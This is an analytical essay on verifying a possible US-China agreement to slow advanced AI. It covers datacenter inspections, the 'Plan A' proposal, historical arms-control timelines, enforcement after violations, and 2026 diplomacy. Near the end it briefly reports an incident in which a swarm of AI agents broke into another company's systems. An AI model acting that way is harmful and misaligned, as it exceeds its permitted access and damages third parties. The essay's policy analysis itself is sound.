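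Unplugging cables is a compromise between these positions. At the reference site, inspectors could have the compute-fabric cables between the sixteen scalable units disconnected and then check them by eye. Each unit could still serve users. A unit has 576 GPUs. If each counts as 2.5 H100s and runs at 40% of full speed, the unit could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, roughly half of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. Unplugging the cables would therefore not satisfy a verifier worried about every secret training run, but it could slow the largest runs within months, at a small fraction of the cost of a shutdown.

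### Plan A

The best-known proposal for a verified deal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained the plan in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could verify what those companies were doing. The companies would publish almost everything about how they train models, but users' conversations would stay private. The agreement would start with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain.

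Publishing the research makes verification easier. Much of the equipment for secret evaluation exists because the prover will not show its methods to a rival. If the methods are public, an inspector can read the code for a research job and compare it with the log. However, the verifier still has to check that nothing else ran on the chips, without seeing the conversations on the chips that serve users.

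Kokotajlo argues that the deal is verifiable because about 99% of AI computing power is in large datacenters that states could declare. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, or 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new datacenter. The assumptions for the large site imply a somewhat higher worldwide cost of $14 billion to $18 billion, or 1.3% to 1.6% of the racks' price, but both figures are rough. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary, reports that the plan aims to track 98.5% of chips and allows one to two years to develop the verification technology. The plan assumes that states have about ten years before someone could build powerful AI on hardware that nobody can track.

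A target of 98.5% would leave 750,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for in a stock of 50 million. A party that held all of them could repeat Meta's run 68 times in 100 days. About 3% of the world's stock has probably been diverted despite US export controls, which lack China's cooperation, so the target is ambitious but not absurd.

Kokotajlo replies that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects that have nearly all the hardware and share their research. This argument holds while the open projects are advancing. But Plan A has them pause in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts, and after that a covert project would only need to reach the same level and keep going. The argument then depends on how long catching up would take and how soon the other side would notice.

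Plan A also covers what should happen if the deal collapses. By then the world would have far more chips, so a renewed race would be faster than the one the deal stopped. Kokotajlo wants the datacenters built after the deal to be destroyed in that case. It is hard to see how this would work without force, since a state that had decided to race would have little reason to destroy its own chips. Its rival would need some way to reach them.

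The political objections are probably more serious than the technical ones. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI 2040 plan gives China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Washington is less likely to accept those concessions than any others, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Being able to verify compliance does not give both countries a reason to sign. Kokotajlo replies that AI also threatens the country that builds it, through loss of control or a seizure of power at home, so even the leader has a reason to slow down. *AI 2040* still puts the chance of anything like its plan happening at only 5% to 20%.

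### From signature to working inspections

Past agreements suggest how long the gap between signing and detection might last.

| Agreement | Signing | Inspections could begin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | July 1988 | 7 months |
| New START | April 2010 | April 2011 | 1 year |
| IAEA safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | February 1972, in the first country | 3 years 7 months |
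| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | June 1997 | 4 years 5 months |

The INF Treaty could be enforced quickly because it had two main parties, a modest number of known sites and detailed inspection rules that negotiators had already written. The United States set up a new inspection agency within weeks of signing. Getting the equipment ready took longer. The X-ray scanner for missiles leaving the Soviet factory at Votkinsk did not come into use until 1990.

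The safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty were slower because each country had to conclude its own agreement with the IAEA. Finland's took effect in 1972, but the one covering West Germany, Italy and several of their neighbours did not until 1977. The Chemical Weapons Convention could not take effect until 65 countries had ratified it. Two states making an AI agreement could avoid these delays at first, but would face them as soon as they tried to include every other state with a large datacenter.

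These gaps exclude the negotiations, which began in 1981 for the INF Treaty. When the parties disagree about verification, the delay can last for decades. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. A complete ban was not ready for signature until 1996.

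The difference between three and seven inspections seems small compared with the uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 50 suspicious tremors a year and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would find it 6% of the time, and seven would find it 14% of the time. To deter a cheater who keeps the gain even when caught, the penalty would have to be about 17 times the gain with three inspections and about seven times the gain with seven. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither number would have guaranteed detection.

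The INF Treaty seems the best guide for a shutdown of large AI sites, because both rely mainly on inspectors who visit known sites and count what is there. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests, might be a better guide for workload monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1974, argued for years over how to measure the size of an explosion, and brought the treaty into force only in 1990.

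### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that better monitoring can sometimes make an agreement less likely. In Daley's example, which is close to the reference case, the United States and China must each declare every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it.

Demands for inspection and fear of spying reinforce each other. To check a declaration, the verifier needs information about chips, traffic and workloads. The same information can reveal how fast the prover could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Better analysis software increases this risk because it can combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, hiring records and publications to infer a laboratory's schedule. The prover must also consider what future AI systems could extract from stored data.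 It therefore restricts access, which leaves the verifier less certain. Politicians who dislike the agreement then cite that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which makes the prover more afraid of spying.

Daley supports each step with research on arms control. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that agreements are rare partly because the access that reassures one side exposes the other. Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification shows that politicians decide what counts as "adequate" verification. During the test-ban debates, for instance, opponents stressed that a country could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. The technique was real, but its practical importance depended on geology and construction, and each side chose assumptions about these that suited it.

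The risk is real, but one way to reduce it is to limit the information that leaves the building. A secure evaluation environment that releases one combined verdict a day reveals almost nothing to the verifier about a laboratory's schedule. Daley calls this property "filterability", meaning that the prover can check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Recent work has measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this works for a whole monitoring system against a hostile state. Filtering also can't hide how many chips a country has, because the registry has to disclose that number. This may matter less, since companies and analysts already publish much of this information.

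Another reply is to set the standard before anyone sees results. If the treaty requires a 95% chance of detecting 5,000 missing chips within two months, a critic who wants 99% has to argue for reopening the treaty, not just describe another way to cheat. The decision would still be political, but attempts to change the standard would be easier to recognise. Daley similarly suggests that, for tests, the two sides agree on the threats in advance, have other teams repeat the results, and publish the uncertainty in those results but not instructions for evasion.

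History also supports joint testing. Daley cites a group of scientists who spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the 1996 test ban. In a faster case, American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force two years later. Warmer relations also helped, but better monitoring did not harm relations between the two sides.

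Daley gives no example of an AI monitor that made two parties less willing to cooperate, so the loop's strength is a matter of judgement. It should be weakest for a shutdown, where inspectors learn little except the number and layout of the switched-off machines, and strongest for limits on use, where the verifier's software has to process the text of conversations. States that fear each other's spies therefore have another reason to begin with simple agreements.

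The whole argument assumes that both sides want some restraint, which no monitor can guarantee. Daley notes that a state expecting a lasting and decisive lead has no reason to warn its rival of its progress.

### What happens after a violation

Detection helps only if there is time to respond before the cheater gets what it wanted. Daley writes that discovering a run after the cheater has trained and copied the model gives the verifier information, but too late to serve as a warning.

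Governments have usually been slow to respond to treaty violations. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in July 2014 but did not leave the treaty until August 2019. A hidden fleet of 20,000 H100s could repeat Meta's largest Llama 3 training run in about eight weeks, so it could complete about thirty such runs during a five-year delay.

Referring violations to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does, would not help, because the United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions. A neutral panel could rule on the evidence, but neither government is likely to let outsiders decide a question of national security. The two states would probably have to write their responses to violations into the agreement and carry them out themselves.

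Daley proposes graduated consequences, including stricter inspection and states suspending access to each other's markets. A timetable might give the accused state two days to admit inspectors to the suspect site and two weeks to explain what they find, with the site switched off in the meantime. If the explanation fails, the other state could suspend trade or lift its own limits by an equal amount. The steps before that would take less than three weeks, leaving time to interrupt an eight-week run if the alarm comes early.

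A state can respond to a violation by lifting its own limits without anyone's permission. But that would restart the race the agreement was supposed to prevent, and a violator that expected to win might not see it as a penalty. Restricting the violator's market access is a better penalty in that respect, though companies that profit from the trade would oppose it. A fast response also risks punishing a state over a false alarm, because a deadline of days leaves little time to discover that the cause was a software fault. The early steps should therefore be easy to reverse.

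### Washington and Beijing in December 2026

Official talks between the US and China have not covered verification. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two governments agreed during Xi Jinping's state visit in September to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, and another round is due in November. In a November speech reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared test methods could be a first step towards joint work on monitors, but they give neither side a right to inspect anything.

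Public statements do not yet specify who would staff the incident channel or what should follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there seems to be no public record of a separate November round of the AI dialogue. Their understanding about military AI is known only from Bessent's remarks. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. A fourth meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects tariffs to be on the agenda.

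The United States does not appear to have stated a position on verifying an AI agreement, and its statements about regulation have been mixed. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). On the same day, Fox News reported that he said both he and Xi wanted regulations (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). The administration's policy has been more consistent, and in the week of the summit it tightened its rules on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips.

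China speaks more warmly about cooperation but has not publicly offered inspections either. In September, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Before that meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi has also promoted open-source AI and help for developing countries. Neither policy implies that China would welcome foreign inspectors, and its complaints about location tracking in Nvidia's chips suggest that it would be very suspicious of any monitoring equipment.

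Unofficial contacts have gone on for longer. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. IFP wants the US government to use the official dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. This would be a modest change to existing talks and would not commit either side to an agreement.

The wider trend in arms control is discouraging. New START expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) describes this as the end of the last binding transparency rules for American and Russian strategic nuclear forces. Uppsala University (2026) finds that nearly 40% of all arms control agreements have no oversight. The two governments could easily sign an AI agreement that has none either, so a signed agreement would not prove that anyone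 could enforce it.

The new US Congress, which meets in January 2027, may be more willing to act than the president. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, says Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would be enough if every Democrat agreed. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

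Even with those votes, Congress could not make the president negotiate with China, but it could fund prototypes, hold hearings on how companies use their chips and pass the laws that inspectors would need. Wiblin suggests attaching funding for the government's AI testing centre to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin guesses that stronger measures would require another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

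### Three possible timetables

All the dates in this table are the author's estimates. They follow from the assumptions and are not predictions of which scenario will happen.

| | Emergency | Sustained program | Present effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | A severe AI incident in June 2027 changes both governments' minds | Both governments fund joint development from October 2027 | Small nonprofits and companies continue alone |
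| States sign | September 2027: large sites switch off | Early 2031: limits on training and models | 2027 or 2028: at most a promise to report incidents |
| They can detect a large site that is running | October 2027 from satellites and power data; April 2028 with inspectors | Late 2031 | No access rights |
| They can detect secret training at declared sites | September 2029 to March 2030 | October 2032 | December 2036 at the earliest, if states then grant access |
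| They can act on secret training | Mid-2030 | October 2033 | No date |

In the emergency scenario, the two leaders sign an executive agreement within three months of the incident and write the penalties into its text. Inspectors start work seven months after the signing, as they did under the INF Treaty. The date for detecting secret training allows six months for a prototype, twelve for a pilot, six to twelve for manufacture and installation, and then a few months to learn what false alarms look like. This assumes that the red team finds no flaw that requires a new design, which could add six months or more.

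In the sustained program scenario, US funding starts with the new budget year in October 2027, and development takes the five years that Harack and colleagues consider necessary. Negotiations begin under the president who takes office in January 2029 and last two years. Ratification and new laws on access take about another year, and simple inspections start by late 2031. The states then run the workload monitors for a year before they treat an alarm as grounds for penalties. This timetable leaves the most time for joint tests, but also the most time for elections and disputes that could stop it.

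If effort stays at its present level, with no government program, development would take ten years, twice as long as Harack and colleagues' five, though this is little more than a guess. No factory would have a reason to produce the equipment in quantity, and no law would let inspectors in. A finished design would still save the time needed to invent one in an emergency.

Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI systems will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If that is right, only the shutdown in the emergency scenario could be enforced in time, and the monitors for secret training would come too late in all three scenarios. If progress takes ten years longer, a sustained program would have time to finish and correct its mistakes.

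Work on the monitors can begin before an incident or a signed agreement. If the emergency scenario's development program began in January 2027 instead of September, datacenters could restart eight months sooner. With idle hardware costing $760 million a day, that would save about $185 billion. The UN brief's lowest estimate for developing the technology is tens of millions of dollars, thousands of times less.
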